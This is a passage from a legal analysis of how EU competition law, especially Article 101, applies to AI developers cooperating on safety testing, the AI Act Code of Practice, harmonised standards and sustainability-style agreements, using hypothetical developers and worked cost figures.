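Without evidence of such a plan, D could find it hard to win. In *EMC Development AB v European Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a Swedish company that had developed a new type of cement, after a dispute of about nine years. The company had complained that producers of Portland cement, the established type, used an official European standard to keep it out of the market. The standard gave great importance to the percentage of Portland cement in the final product, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2010).

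The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005, and the company failed to show that the Commission had made a clear error. The company had not proved that the producers and the committee's chairman worked together to exclude rival products, that the procedure was closed, or that the market had changed after the standard was adopted. The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected the company's argument that such standards should be presumed anti-competitive. The Commission had not considered it necessary to decide whether the standard was prescriptive or performance-based.

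D therefore cannot win just by showing that a performance-based standard would have been better. However, in that judgment the EU courts reviewed only how the Commission had handled a complaint and did not rule on the standard itself. A national court hearing D's own claim would examine the standard directly, but D would still have to prove that the standard restricted competition.

D can best prepare by taking part early. Before the vote, it should propose alternative wording, submit supporting test results and ask the technical committee to record whether its model is equally safe. If A, B and C adopt the monitoring rule anyway, D should record which customers leave and the reasons they give.

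## The EU Code of Practice and harmonised AI standards under competition law

Unlike the standards discussed so far, which come mostly from developers or private bodies, the Code of Practice and harmonised standards are official EU instruments that help companies comply with the AI Act. The Code covers general-purpose models, and harmonised standards so far cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Despite the public involvement, developers who discuss these instruments with each other are still subject to Article 101, except where the law leaves them no choice.

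### When the law leaves no choice

Article 101 covers only what companies decide for themselves, so it does not apply when a law requires their conduct and leaves them no room to compete. Lawyers call this the state-compulsion defence, and the European Commission notes that the EU courts have interpreted it narrowly.

In *CIF* (2003), the Court of Justice considered 1923 Italian rules under which match manufacturers belonged to a consortium that divided production among them. It held that a competition authority must disregard national legislation that requires or helps companies to break Article 101. The authority cannot fine companies for doing what the legislation required before its decision to disregard the legislation became final, but it can fine them if they continue afterwards. It can also fine them for past conduct that the legislation only encouraged or made easier. If a Member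 State ordered developers A and B to take turns releasing models, an authority could therefore fine them for complying only if they continued after its decision to disregard the order became final.

*French Beef* (2006) shows that a government's encouragement does not make an anticompetitive agreement lawful. In 2001, during the mad cow disease crisis, French federations of farmers and slaughterhouses agreed to set minimum prices for cattle and suspend beef imports. France's agriculture minister had urged them to reach an agreement. The Commission still fined six federations, and the EU court reduced the fines but upheld the finding that the federations had broken the law.

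A regulator's approval does not shield a company from competition law either. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), a case about abuse of dominance, the German telecoms regulator had approved the company's charges, but the company remained responsible for them because it could still have changed some of its prices.

Official encouragement can reduce a fine, because the Commission's fining guidelines list it as a mitigating circumstance, but it does not protect companies from customers' claims for damages.

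The Guidelines describe the defence in terms of national law. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, although it is EU law, because a developer that carries out a duty under the Act is not making its own decision. But the Act imposes most of its duties on each developer separately and often lets the developer choose how to fulfil them, so the defence covers little of what developers might want to do together.

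### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and a board of Member State representatives later confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

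The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and prove its compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the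 Code's benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

Those benefits became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. The rules for general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but the AI Office could not enforce them until then. It cannot enforce them until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply. The European Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code.

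Under Article 56, the Commission could have gone further by approving the Code through an implementing act, a type of binding decision that would give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked for the Commission's reasoning on this point, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Without such an act, signing the Code is clearly voluntary. Developers would remain responsible for anything the Code leaves open even if the Commission adopted one.

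### Promises to the regulator and deals among signatories

Each developer signs its own form and sends it to the AI Office. The signature is a commitment to the regulator and weak evidence of an agreement with the other signatories. Independent experts wrote the Code, and each company decides which chapters to sign and can withdraw at any time. The companies behind the Dumfries House Principles have a weaker argument that they made no agreement with each other, because they signed a text after two months of negotiations.

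A developer can refuse to sign the Code's copyright chapter because it thinks compliance would cost too much. But if two competing developers agree that neither will sign, they remove the risk that one will gain customers by accepting stricter rules. Their agreement falls under Article 101 even though the AI Act lets each of them refuse.

Signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. HSF Kramer dates the taskforce to February 2026. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement specific measures on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

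At such a meeting, a signatory can safely ask the AI Office what a measure means in front of the other signatories. But it should not say how many more weeks of testing its next model needs. The AI Office's chair can stop a discussion that goes too far, but the AI Office is not the Commission's competition department and cannot give the participants immunity. Its opinion would not bind national authorities or courts either.

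The Code encourages some cooperation. In a recital of the safety and security chapter, the signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to share safety information, provided that these comply with EU law. That law includes Article 101, so the recital does not exempt such exchanges from it, though it can help to show that they have a legitimate purpose.

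Interpreting the Code jointly is riskier when a commitment is vague. Commitment 8 requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If A, B and C agreed on what "appropriate" meant, they would in effect agree on how much each should spend on safety. A low figure would protect all three from a competitor that wanted to spend more.

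The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers an alternative. The study interprets Commitment 8 from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. Each signatory can use it to decide alone how to comply. The study does not bind the AI Office or a court, but competitors who independently follow the same public advice have not made an agreement.

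### A common minimum number of tests

Suppose A, B and C have signed the safety and security chapter, and each is preparing a model with systemic risk. Before a release, A normally runs 300 tests of hacking ability, B runs 200 and C runs 120. After a Taskforce meeting, they agree to run at least 200 each.

Article 55 requires each company to evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to test it adversarially (by attacking it to find weaknesses). The Code describes in more detail how to do this. Neither sets a general number of tests, so the companies chose the figure of 200 themselves.

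| What the companies do | Who decides | Does Article 101 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluates and attacks its own model | The AI Act requires it | No |
| Each uses the Code to show compliance | Each company | Only if they coordinate the decision |
| All three promise to run at least 200 tests | The companies together | Yes |
| All three understand that nobody will run more than 200 | The companies together | Yes, and this is probably a restriction by object |

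The minimum is probably not a restriction by object if each company remains free to run more tests. Only C has to change what it does. The three companies still need to assess the effects of their promise, because together they hold 70% of the market, they have bound themselves to comply, and D had no say in a figure that customers might come to expect from every developer.

They would also find it hard to prove that running 200 tests makes models safer. A developer can reach 200 with easy tests and learn less than it would from 50 difficult ones. If they had to rely on Article 101(3), they would need evidence that C's previous 120 tests missed dangers that the extra 80 would catch.

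Later conduct may show that the minimum is really a maximum. If A cuts its tests from 300 to 200 and its staff describe 200 in internal messages as "what we all agreed", the agreement looks much like the carmakers' understanding not to do better than the law required.

As *French Beef* shows, this analysis would not change if an AI Office official heard the proposal and called it sensible. The companies would be much safer if the official took the idea back to the AI Office, which then published its own advice that 200 tests are normally enough. Each company could then follow the advice without consulting the others, and C could argue for a different method.

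If the EU made 200 tests compulsory, the three developers would not need an agreement to run them, but Article 101 would still prohibit them from agreeing not to run more.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than the Code. The Commission first sends a request to a recognised European standards body. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that work through national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it meets the request and the AI Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

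Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Code does not offer this presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) points out.

A company can still comply with the AI Act without following the standard, so it cannot use the state-compulsion defence to justify an agreement to follow it. But the presumption gives the company a strong commercial reason to choose the standard, which makes open participation, transparency and access more important. In a draft of its request, the European Commission said the standards should support "equal conditions of competition", in particular for small and medium-sized companies.

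In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law once its reference was published in the Official Journal, so the Court could interpret it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting process.

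In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity", although the above could suggest that writing a harmonised standard is a public task outside Article 101. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the result. It can reject a draft AI standard but cannot interfere in its technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

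*EMC Development* (2010) supports the view that official status does not exempt a standard from Article 101. The cement standard in that case was also a harmonised standard that the Commission had requested. The maker of the new type of cement lost for lack of evidence, but the Commission and the General Court examined its complaint under Article 101 rather than dismissing it because the standard was official.

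In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that the public has an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law.

D can therefore ask the Commission for a harmonised AI standard once its reference is published. The judgment helps D much less while competitors are still writing the standard. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court has not decided whether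 the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

### When Article 101 covers the standards body

Under the Guidelines, a recognised European standards body is subject to competition law if it is an undertaking or an association of undertakings. CEN and CENELEC could be undertakings when they license standards for sale, since this is an economic activity. Their status as associations of undertakings depends on whether companies coordinate through them.

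A body that sets standards in the exercise of public powers falls outside the competition rules. In *SELEX* (2009), the Court of Justice applied this exception to Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic control. CEN and CENELEC are not intergovernmental, so the comparison with Eurocontrol is weak.

The Court has also distinguished bodies in which public representatives have a majority and must follow public-interest criteria. JTC 21 does not clearly fit this description either. Seven Commission officials were registered with it as observers by February 2026, but they have no vote and do not write the standards. However, national standards bodies appoint the experts, so companies do not control the committee directly. No judgment settles how this case law applies to JTC 21.

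If A, B and C agree before a meeting to vote down D's method whatever its merits, Article 101 applies to their agreement, whether or not it applies to CEN and CENELEC.

### One standard published, the rest delayed

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and a new request in June 2025 moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21. The committee explained that the work was technically complex, consensus took time, and many of its experts had never written a standard.

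To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier public enquiry was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that enquiry would then go into the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. It could still hurt a small developer whose valid objection comes too late for the first version, particularly if customers demand compliance immediately.

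CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July. It covers quality management, meaning how a company controls and documents its development of AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and on logging what AI systems do (*prEN 18229-1*) went to public enquiry in May.

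| Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Reference published in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | In public enquiry; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | In public enquiry; publication planned for May 2027 |
| General-purpose models | No request from the Commission as of October 2026 |

The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The Omnibus postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

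The delay gives companies a reason to agree among themselves on what the law will require. Such an agreement would have no special protection, even if it copied a draft from JTC 21. The Commission could fill the gap by adopting its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act, and Article 101 would not apply to that decision. However, the Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt any at that stage.

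### Who takes part in JTC 21

JTC 21's participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profits. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

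The Commission has no official figures on participation. It cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This weakens the claim that industry dominates numerically, but does not show who has the most influence. Large companies can pay several experts to attend every meeting, and an independent consultant may have a developer as a client.

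Outsiders cannot easily check which companies' employees take part in the committee's work. Its membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved, and under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings.

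In their defence, CEN and CENELEC say that anyone can take part in the public enquiry on each draft, and that their website and newsletter go beyond their usual practice. The Commission adds that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that rules like those for its own expert groups, which exclude people with conflicts of interest, would shut out the companies that build AI systems. It also notes that the EU funds organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment to take part. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on quality and risk management.

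These arrangements partly provide the open participation expected under competition law. Transparency is weaker, because outsiders can comment on a finished draft but may not learn which competitor proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative. A company in D's position would need records of this to prove that its rivals had captured the committee.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their standards, but she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. The decision does not address Article 101, and a developer that suspects its rivals of misusing JTC 21 would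 still have to bring its own complaint.

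## Sustainability agreements as a model for safety cooperation

Under the ordinary rules on standards, competitors find it hard to justify a binding safety standard, because the Commission normally considers compulsory compliance unnecessary. Chapter 9 of the Guidelines, on sustainability agreements, however, allows binding standards on certain conditions and counts some benefits to the wider public. AI developers can rely on it directly only if their safety work qualifies as sustainability.

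### What Chapter 9 covers

The European Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources while leaving future generations able to meet their own needs. Its open-ended list of objectives includes cutting pollution, upholding human rights, building resilient infrastructure and improving animal welfare. Any cooperation between competitors that pursues such an objective is a sustainability agreement.

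The chapter addresses a market failure in which companies and their customers may ignore harm to other people, such as pollution. The Commission expects governments to deal with most such harm through regulation, but accepts that agreements between competitors can sometimes address what regulation leaves out.

A joint research project can also be a sustainability agreement and still be covered by the R&D block exemption. If Chapter 9 conflicts with the chapter on research, the parties may rely on whichever is more favourable. Chapter 9 has its own rules for sustainability standards.

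Four kinds of agreement generally fall outside Article 101. The last column suggests AI equivalents.

| Agreement | The Commission's example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| To obey precise rules in a binding treaty that a state has not fully implemented or enforced | A ban on child labour | A precise ban in a future AI treaty |
| On internal conduct, not economic activity | Printing fewer documents | Teaching office staff to recognise phishing emails |
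| To set up a database about suppliers or distributors, with no duty to use or avoid them | Which suppliers pay a living wage | Which data suppliers treat their workers fairly |
| To run an awareness campaign that does not advertise specific products | The environmental impact of consumption | How to recognise AI-generated fraud |

Safety testing would not count as internal conduct, because it affects the quality and release of the models that developers sell.

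### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

Some AI safety work fits the objectives listed in Chapter 9, although the chapter does not mention AI. A standard that stops AI agents from disrupting power networks makes infrastructure more resilient, and a test for discriminatory decisions protects human rights. The reference to future generations could cover a catastrophe with permanent effects. The harm need not be environmental, since one of the European Commission's examples is about fat in processed food.

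There are also good arguments against including AI safety in general under Chapter 9. The definition starts from the use of resources, and a jailbreak does not use up anything future generations will need. The Commission links the chapter to the European Green Deal and the United Nations' development goals. If Chapter 9 covered every measure that protects people from a product, it would cover nearly all product-safety standards, yet the Commission discusses safety standards in Chapter 7.

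Developers would therefore do better to name a specific harm than to rely on "AI safety". They have a good case for a standard that protects hospitals or power networks, and a weak one for a standard that only stops an agent from deleting its own user's files.

No published proposal to apply Chapter 9 to AI safety had come to light by early December 2026. Hua and Belfield wrote before the chapter existed, but noted that sustainability concerns were challenging competition law's focus on consumers. They also thought the Commission's temporary guidance on cooperation during COVID-19 might lead to a more flexible reading of Article 101(3), which would help AI developers.

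### Borrowing the method

Developers whose work falls outside the definition can still use part of the chapter's reasoning. The European Commission applies the four conditions of Article 101(3) to sustainability agreements just as it does to all others. It bases its approach to wider benefits on an analogy with court judgments about related markets, and none of those judgments depended on an environmental aim.

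The soft safe harbour is harder to apply to AI safety standards. It sets six conditions under which the Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. Developers cannot claim it if their agreement falls outside the definition of a sustainability agreement, but meeting the conditions would still help them show that their standard does little harm to competition.

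The Commission's reasons for treating sustainability standards separately support extending the safe harbour to AI safety standards. It observes that sustainability standards can be expensive to follow, that compatibility between products matters less for them, and that many set a goal without prescribing a technology. Many AI safety standards share these features.

Galli and Santoni (2026) point out that a company may face liability for agreeing with competitors to phase out less sustainable inputs, while one that undercuts them with less compliant products generally does not. Companies that act first are therefore at a commercial disadvantage, as are AI developers that test for longer than their rivals.

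Sustainable development is a core principle of the Treaty on European Union, but AI safety has no comparable status there. Marco Colino (2024) also doubts that sustainability itself deserves special treatment. She finds little empirical evidence that antitrust law stands in its way, and warns that a laxer policy could be particularly harmful in the United States, where enforcement is already too weak. The evidence that competition law blocks AI safety work is no stronger, since most of it comes from developers who would benefit from looser rules.

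### How a genuine objective affects the analysis

A sustainability objective can stop an authority from classing an agreement as a restriction by object, but it does not take the agreement outside Article 101(1). According to the European Commission, the authority must examine the agreement's effects if the parties substantiate that sustainability is its main object and this raises a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful enough by its nature to be a restriction by object. A system for monitoring compliance helps to show that the objective is genuine.

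The parties cannot use this route to disguise price fixing or limits on output or innovation. An agreement to do no more than the law requires, as in *Car Emissions*, is still a restriction by object. So is an agreement on how to pass a standard's costs on to customers. Developers A, B and C could each raise prices after adopting a safety standard, but they could not agree on a safety surcharge.

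After *CD Tondela*, a legitimate aim is not enough by itself. Developers would therefore have a weak argument if they said that an agreed pause disguises nothing because they would be openly limiting output to prevent a disaster.

### The soft safe harbour

Suppose several developers adopt the isolation standard for tests of AI agents, and that it counts as a sustainability standard because its purpose is to protect infrastructure. It must then meet all six conditions to qualify for the safe harbour.

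| Condition | How the isolation standard can meet it |
|---|---|
| 1. The procedure is transparent and all interested competitors can take part | Publish drafts and let every developer help choose the final text |
| 2. Outsiders have no direct or indirect duty to comply | Leave them free to test in other lawful ways, without pressure on their customers |
| 3. Participants may be bound, but stay free to apply higher standards | Require isolation and allow stricter methods |
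| 4. Participants exchange no commercially sensitive information that the standard does not need | Discuss test systems, but not launch dates |
| 5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the standard and any label | Let any developer adopt it later on the same terms |
| 6. Either prices do not rise significantly and quality does not fall significantly, or the participants' combined share is at most 20% in every affected market | Depends on the participants |

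The third condition makes the biggest difference for safety. Under the ordinary rules, a promise to isolate every test creates a moderate risk because it binds the participants. The third condition lets them make that promise and check that everyone keeps it.

If only C and D adopt the standard, their combined share of model access is 14%, so they meet the sixth condition without showing how the standard affects prices. But the limit applies in every affected market. If access for coding is a separate market, they have 27% of it by value and must rely on the price and quality test instead. They cannot reduce this share by counting only the agents the standard covers, because the European Commission counts all the participants' products in the market.

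A, B and C have 70% of the market, so they must also pass the price and quality test. Suppose isolation costs them €35 million a year, or 0.5% of their combined sales of €7 billion. Even if they passed on the whole cost, prices would rise by only about 0.5%. The Commission gives no percentage for a significant price rise, because what counts as significant depends on the product and the market. In one of its examples, a fair-wage label covers 85% of clothing sales, and estimates of the label's effect on prices range from -0.5% to +0.8%. The Commission considers appreciable harm unlikely in that case.

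A, B and C could therefore qualify despite their large share. Their main difficulty may be quality. If isolation delayed every new model by two months, customers would wait longer for better products, and an authority could count the delay as a significant loss of quality.

As under the ordinary rules, a standard that fails a condition needs an individual assessment. In the example about fat, the food manufacturers also have 70% of the market. They recommend maximum fat levels, and a national advertising campaign makes it likely that every manufacturer will follow them. The Commission still considers harm unlikely, because the manufacturers compete on price, taste and other qualities and may start competing to offer the least fat. A, B and C could make a similar argument for a recommended maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, though the argument would be weaker if the maximum were binding.

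### Limits on output

The European Commission's definition of sustainability standards excludes agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned. An agreed pause or a cap on the number of new models therefore cannot qualify for the safe harbour, even if the participants have less than 20% of the market.

It is less clear how this exclusion applies to an agreement to withdraw dangerous products. The Commission says competitors may want to phase out unsustainable products and may adopt standards to do so, but a phase-out also reduces output of those products. In its washing machine example, all the manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which make up about 35% of sales. Buyers of those models will pay at least €40 to €70 more for a machine.

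The Commission thinks this agreement probably restricts competition but meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The average buyer recovers the extra cost within one or two years through lower electricity and water bills. Earlier advertising campaigns had failed to change what people bought, so a less restrictive agreement would not have worked. The example does not show where the exclusion begins, because the price rise and the manufacturers' market share would probably have ruled out the safe harbour anyway. Developers who agree to withdraw agents that fail a safety test should expect to justify their agreement under Article 101(3) too.

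Chapter 9 may help a short pause meet the last of those conditions. The Commission accepts that competition can disappear for a limited time if this does not affect how competition develops later. Its example is a temporary limit on one variant of a product while the companies introduce a sustainable substitute. A two-month delay for one type of agent might be comparable, but a halt to all large training runs would not be, because the lost research would affect competition after the halt ended.

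### Benefits to customers and the public

If a standard restricts competition, its benefits must at least make up for the harm to consumers in the relevant market. The European Commission recognises three kinds of benefit.

Individual use value comes from using the product. If a safer agent makes fewer mistakes in a bank's accounts, the bank benefits directly.

Individual non-use value comes from customers' concern for others. A company may pay more for a model that criminals cannot easily misuse, even if it does not expect to be a victim. Developers could survey customers to measure how much they value this, but the Commission warns that people's answers may differ from what they buy. It also tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers, which developers who care deeply about catastrophic risk could easily do.

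Collective benefits reach a wider section of society, whatever individual customers think of the product. They count only if the customers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or form part of that group. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But people who buy sustainable cotton clothes in the EU do not usually live where the cotton grows, so the local environmental benefits are not collective benefits to them. Those benefits count only as non-use value, if buyers will pay more for such clothes.

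Under this rule, developers have a stronger argument if their agreement helps prevent a cyberattack on European hospitals than if it helps prevent one in a country where they have few customers. Indirect customers also count. If a bank builds a chatbot on A's model, the chatbot's users may be among the consumers, which makes a substantial overlap easier to show.

PYMNTS's *The EU's Draft Horizontal Guidelines* criticised the 2022 draft for excluding benefits to people outside the relevant market. The final text still requires customers themselves to receive enough of the benefit. A safety standard can therefore benefit society as a whole without meeting this requirement.

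### A price rise and a rare catastrophe

Suppose A, B and C adopt a stricter standard that raises their prices by 1%. Their customers spend €7 billion a year, so the customers pay about €70 million more each year. Without the standard, there is a 1% chance each year that AI agents will cause €500 billion of damage in the EU. The standard reduces that chance to 0.9%. The customers would suffer a fifth of the damage. These figures are invented.

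The expected damage falls by 0.1% of €500 billion, or €500 million a year. The customers' share is €100 million, which exceeds the €70 million they pay. The result depends on how much the standard reduces the risk.

| Reduction in the annual chance | Expected benefit to everyone | Customers' share | Net effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | €50 million | €10 million | -€60 million |
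| 0.05 percentage points | €250 million | €50 million | -€20 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | €500 million | €100 million | +€30 million |
| 0.5 percentage points | €2,500 million | €500 million | +€430 million |

In the second row the public gains more than three times what customers pay, but the standard fails because too little of the gain reaches those customers. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.07 percentage points.

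Nobody could measure such a small difference from experience. A disaster with a 1% annual chance happens about once a century on average, so several decades without one would be weak evidence that the standard worked. Experts could estimate the reduction, but one might reasonably choose the first row and another the last. Later benefits also count for less, because the European Commission requires companies to discount them. At 3% a year, a benefit of €100 million ten years from now is worth about €74 million today.

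The Commission wants benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable, and companies must provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur. This is hard to show for a standard meant to prevent a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening, because the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen even without the standard. Developers can reply that the benefit is the lower risk, which customers enjoy every year, much as they benefit from insurance they never claim on. The Commission has not said whether it would accept this argument.

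Where companies lack the data for a calculation, the Commission allows other evidence if it shows a clearly identifiable and more than marginal benefit to customers. Reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations are particularly valuable. Developers could also concentrate on smaller, more frequent harms. For example, the incident exchange between A and D might show how many break-ins began with a working password on a test system. The cost of those break-ins would be much easier to prove than the cost of a disaster that has never happened.

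Developers would also have to show that they needed an agreement. If the AI Act already requires each developer to isolate its tests, an agreement to obey that rule is not indispensable, but an agreement that set a substantially higher standard than the law could be. If customers already want safer models and can recognise them, the Commission generally expects developers to compete to supply them without an agreement.

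A further difficulty is that collective benefits often require most of the market to take part. C and D can easily use the safe harbour for an agreement between them, but criminals could switch to another developer's model. An agreement among A, B and C would protect more people, but these developers have more market power and need stronger evidence.

### Asking the Commission for guidance

Developers who remain unsure can ask for a guidance letter under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022). Existing law and guidance must not clearly answer the question, and a public answer must be useful. The Commission considers factors such as the economic importance of the product, the size of the investment and whether other companies are likely to adopt the same practice. It can refuse a request that does not fit its enforcement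 priorities.

According to A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025), the Commission issued no guidance letters under its earlier notice, from 2004, until 2020, when it issued two about health care during the pandemic. It issued the first two letters under the 2022 notice in July 2025.

One of these letters was the first to apply Chapter 9. APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk Group, wanted to buy electric container carriers together with its competitors and agree on minimum technical specifications. The carriers were expensive, and different suppliers' charging equipment was incompatible. The Commission saw no competition concerns if the operators could still buy independently, limited how much demand they pooled and exchanged only strictly necessary information, according to De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025). Industrial News'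 *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* adds that the letter applies for five years and only in the European Economic Area.

The other letter allowed BMW, Mercedes, thyssenkrupp and Volkswagen to negotiate patent licences together. Patent owners could refuse to negotiate with the group, other companies in the car industry could join it, and its members were unlikely to account for more than 15% of demand for the patents.

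No later letter had been found by early December 2026, though publication can take time. The Commission issued the ports letter in July 2025 but published its text only on 3 September, as MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025) reports.

### A request about AI safety

The European Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. A, B and C could not ask whether they may pause if an AI model ever becomes dangerous. They could ask about the isolation standard once their plans were sufficiently advanced. Their request would have to include:

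- the names of all the companies involved and one contact address;
- specific questions, such as whether protecting infrastructure from AI agents is a sustainability objective and whether companies with 70% of the market may bind themselves to isolate their tests;
- all relevant facts and documents, including the draft standard, market shares, expected costs and the information they will exchange;
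- their reasons for thinking that existing law does not answer the questions and that a public answer would help others;
- their own assessment under Article 101;
- a declaration that, as far as they know, no national court or authority is already dealing with the agreement;
- a clear indication of any business secrets.

Developers could first discuss the request confidentially with the Commission's competition department. The ports letter took seven months, and a developer could replace its main model in that time, so they should ask about a lasting test method rather than the release of one model.

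A favourable letter would in principle protect them from Commission fines if they relied on it in good faith and the facts they gave were accurate and had not materially changed. It would not bind national authorities or courts, so D or a customer could still sue.

Asking the Commission also carries a risk, because it can use the information to open an investigation even if the companies withdraw their request. This may deter developers who already cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, could ask about their exchange on distillation, but they would have to describe in full something they are already doing.

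An EU letter would also have no effect in the United States, where the three companies are based. De Brauw reports that in 2025 truck manufacturers had to dismantle an emissions partnership with California's air regulator after an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

### Proposals for AI-specific guidance

Most proposals for special guidance on AI safety concern US law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American free-market think tank, asked the FTC and the Department of Justice for clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and were consulting on new ones. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts and agencies should weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. He warns that US courts may not accept safety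 as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Law360 reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them.

No comparable proposal for the EU was known by early December 2026. The closest is from A&L Goodbody, which names AI as one of the sectors where companies could follow the port operators' example and ask for a letter. The Commission could also issue temporary guidance for the whole industry, as it did for essential goods during the pandemic, or add AI examples to the Guidelines.

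An exception in legislation would give developers more certainty. EU farming law has one for sustainability agreements, which may raise prices or reduce output if doing so is indispensable for exceeding the legal standards. The Commission must answer requests for an opinion within four months. In its first opinion, it let producers of organic and other environmentally certified wine in southern France agree with buyers on indicative prices for two years, covering their costs plus a margin of up to 20%. A similar exception for AI could cover a temporary limit on releases, but the EU's legislators would have to define which dangers justify such a limit.
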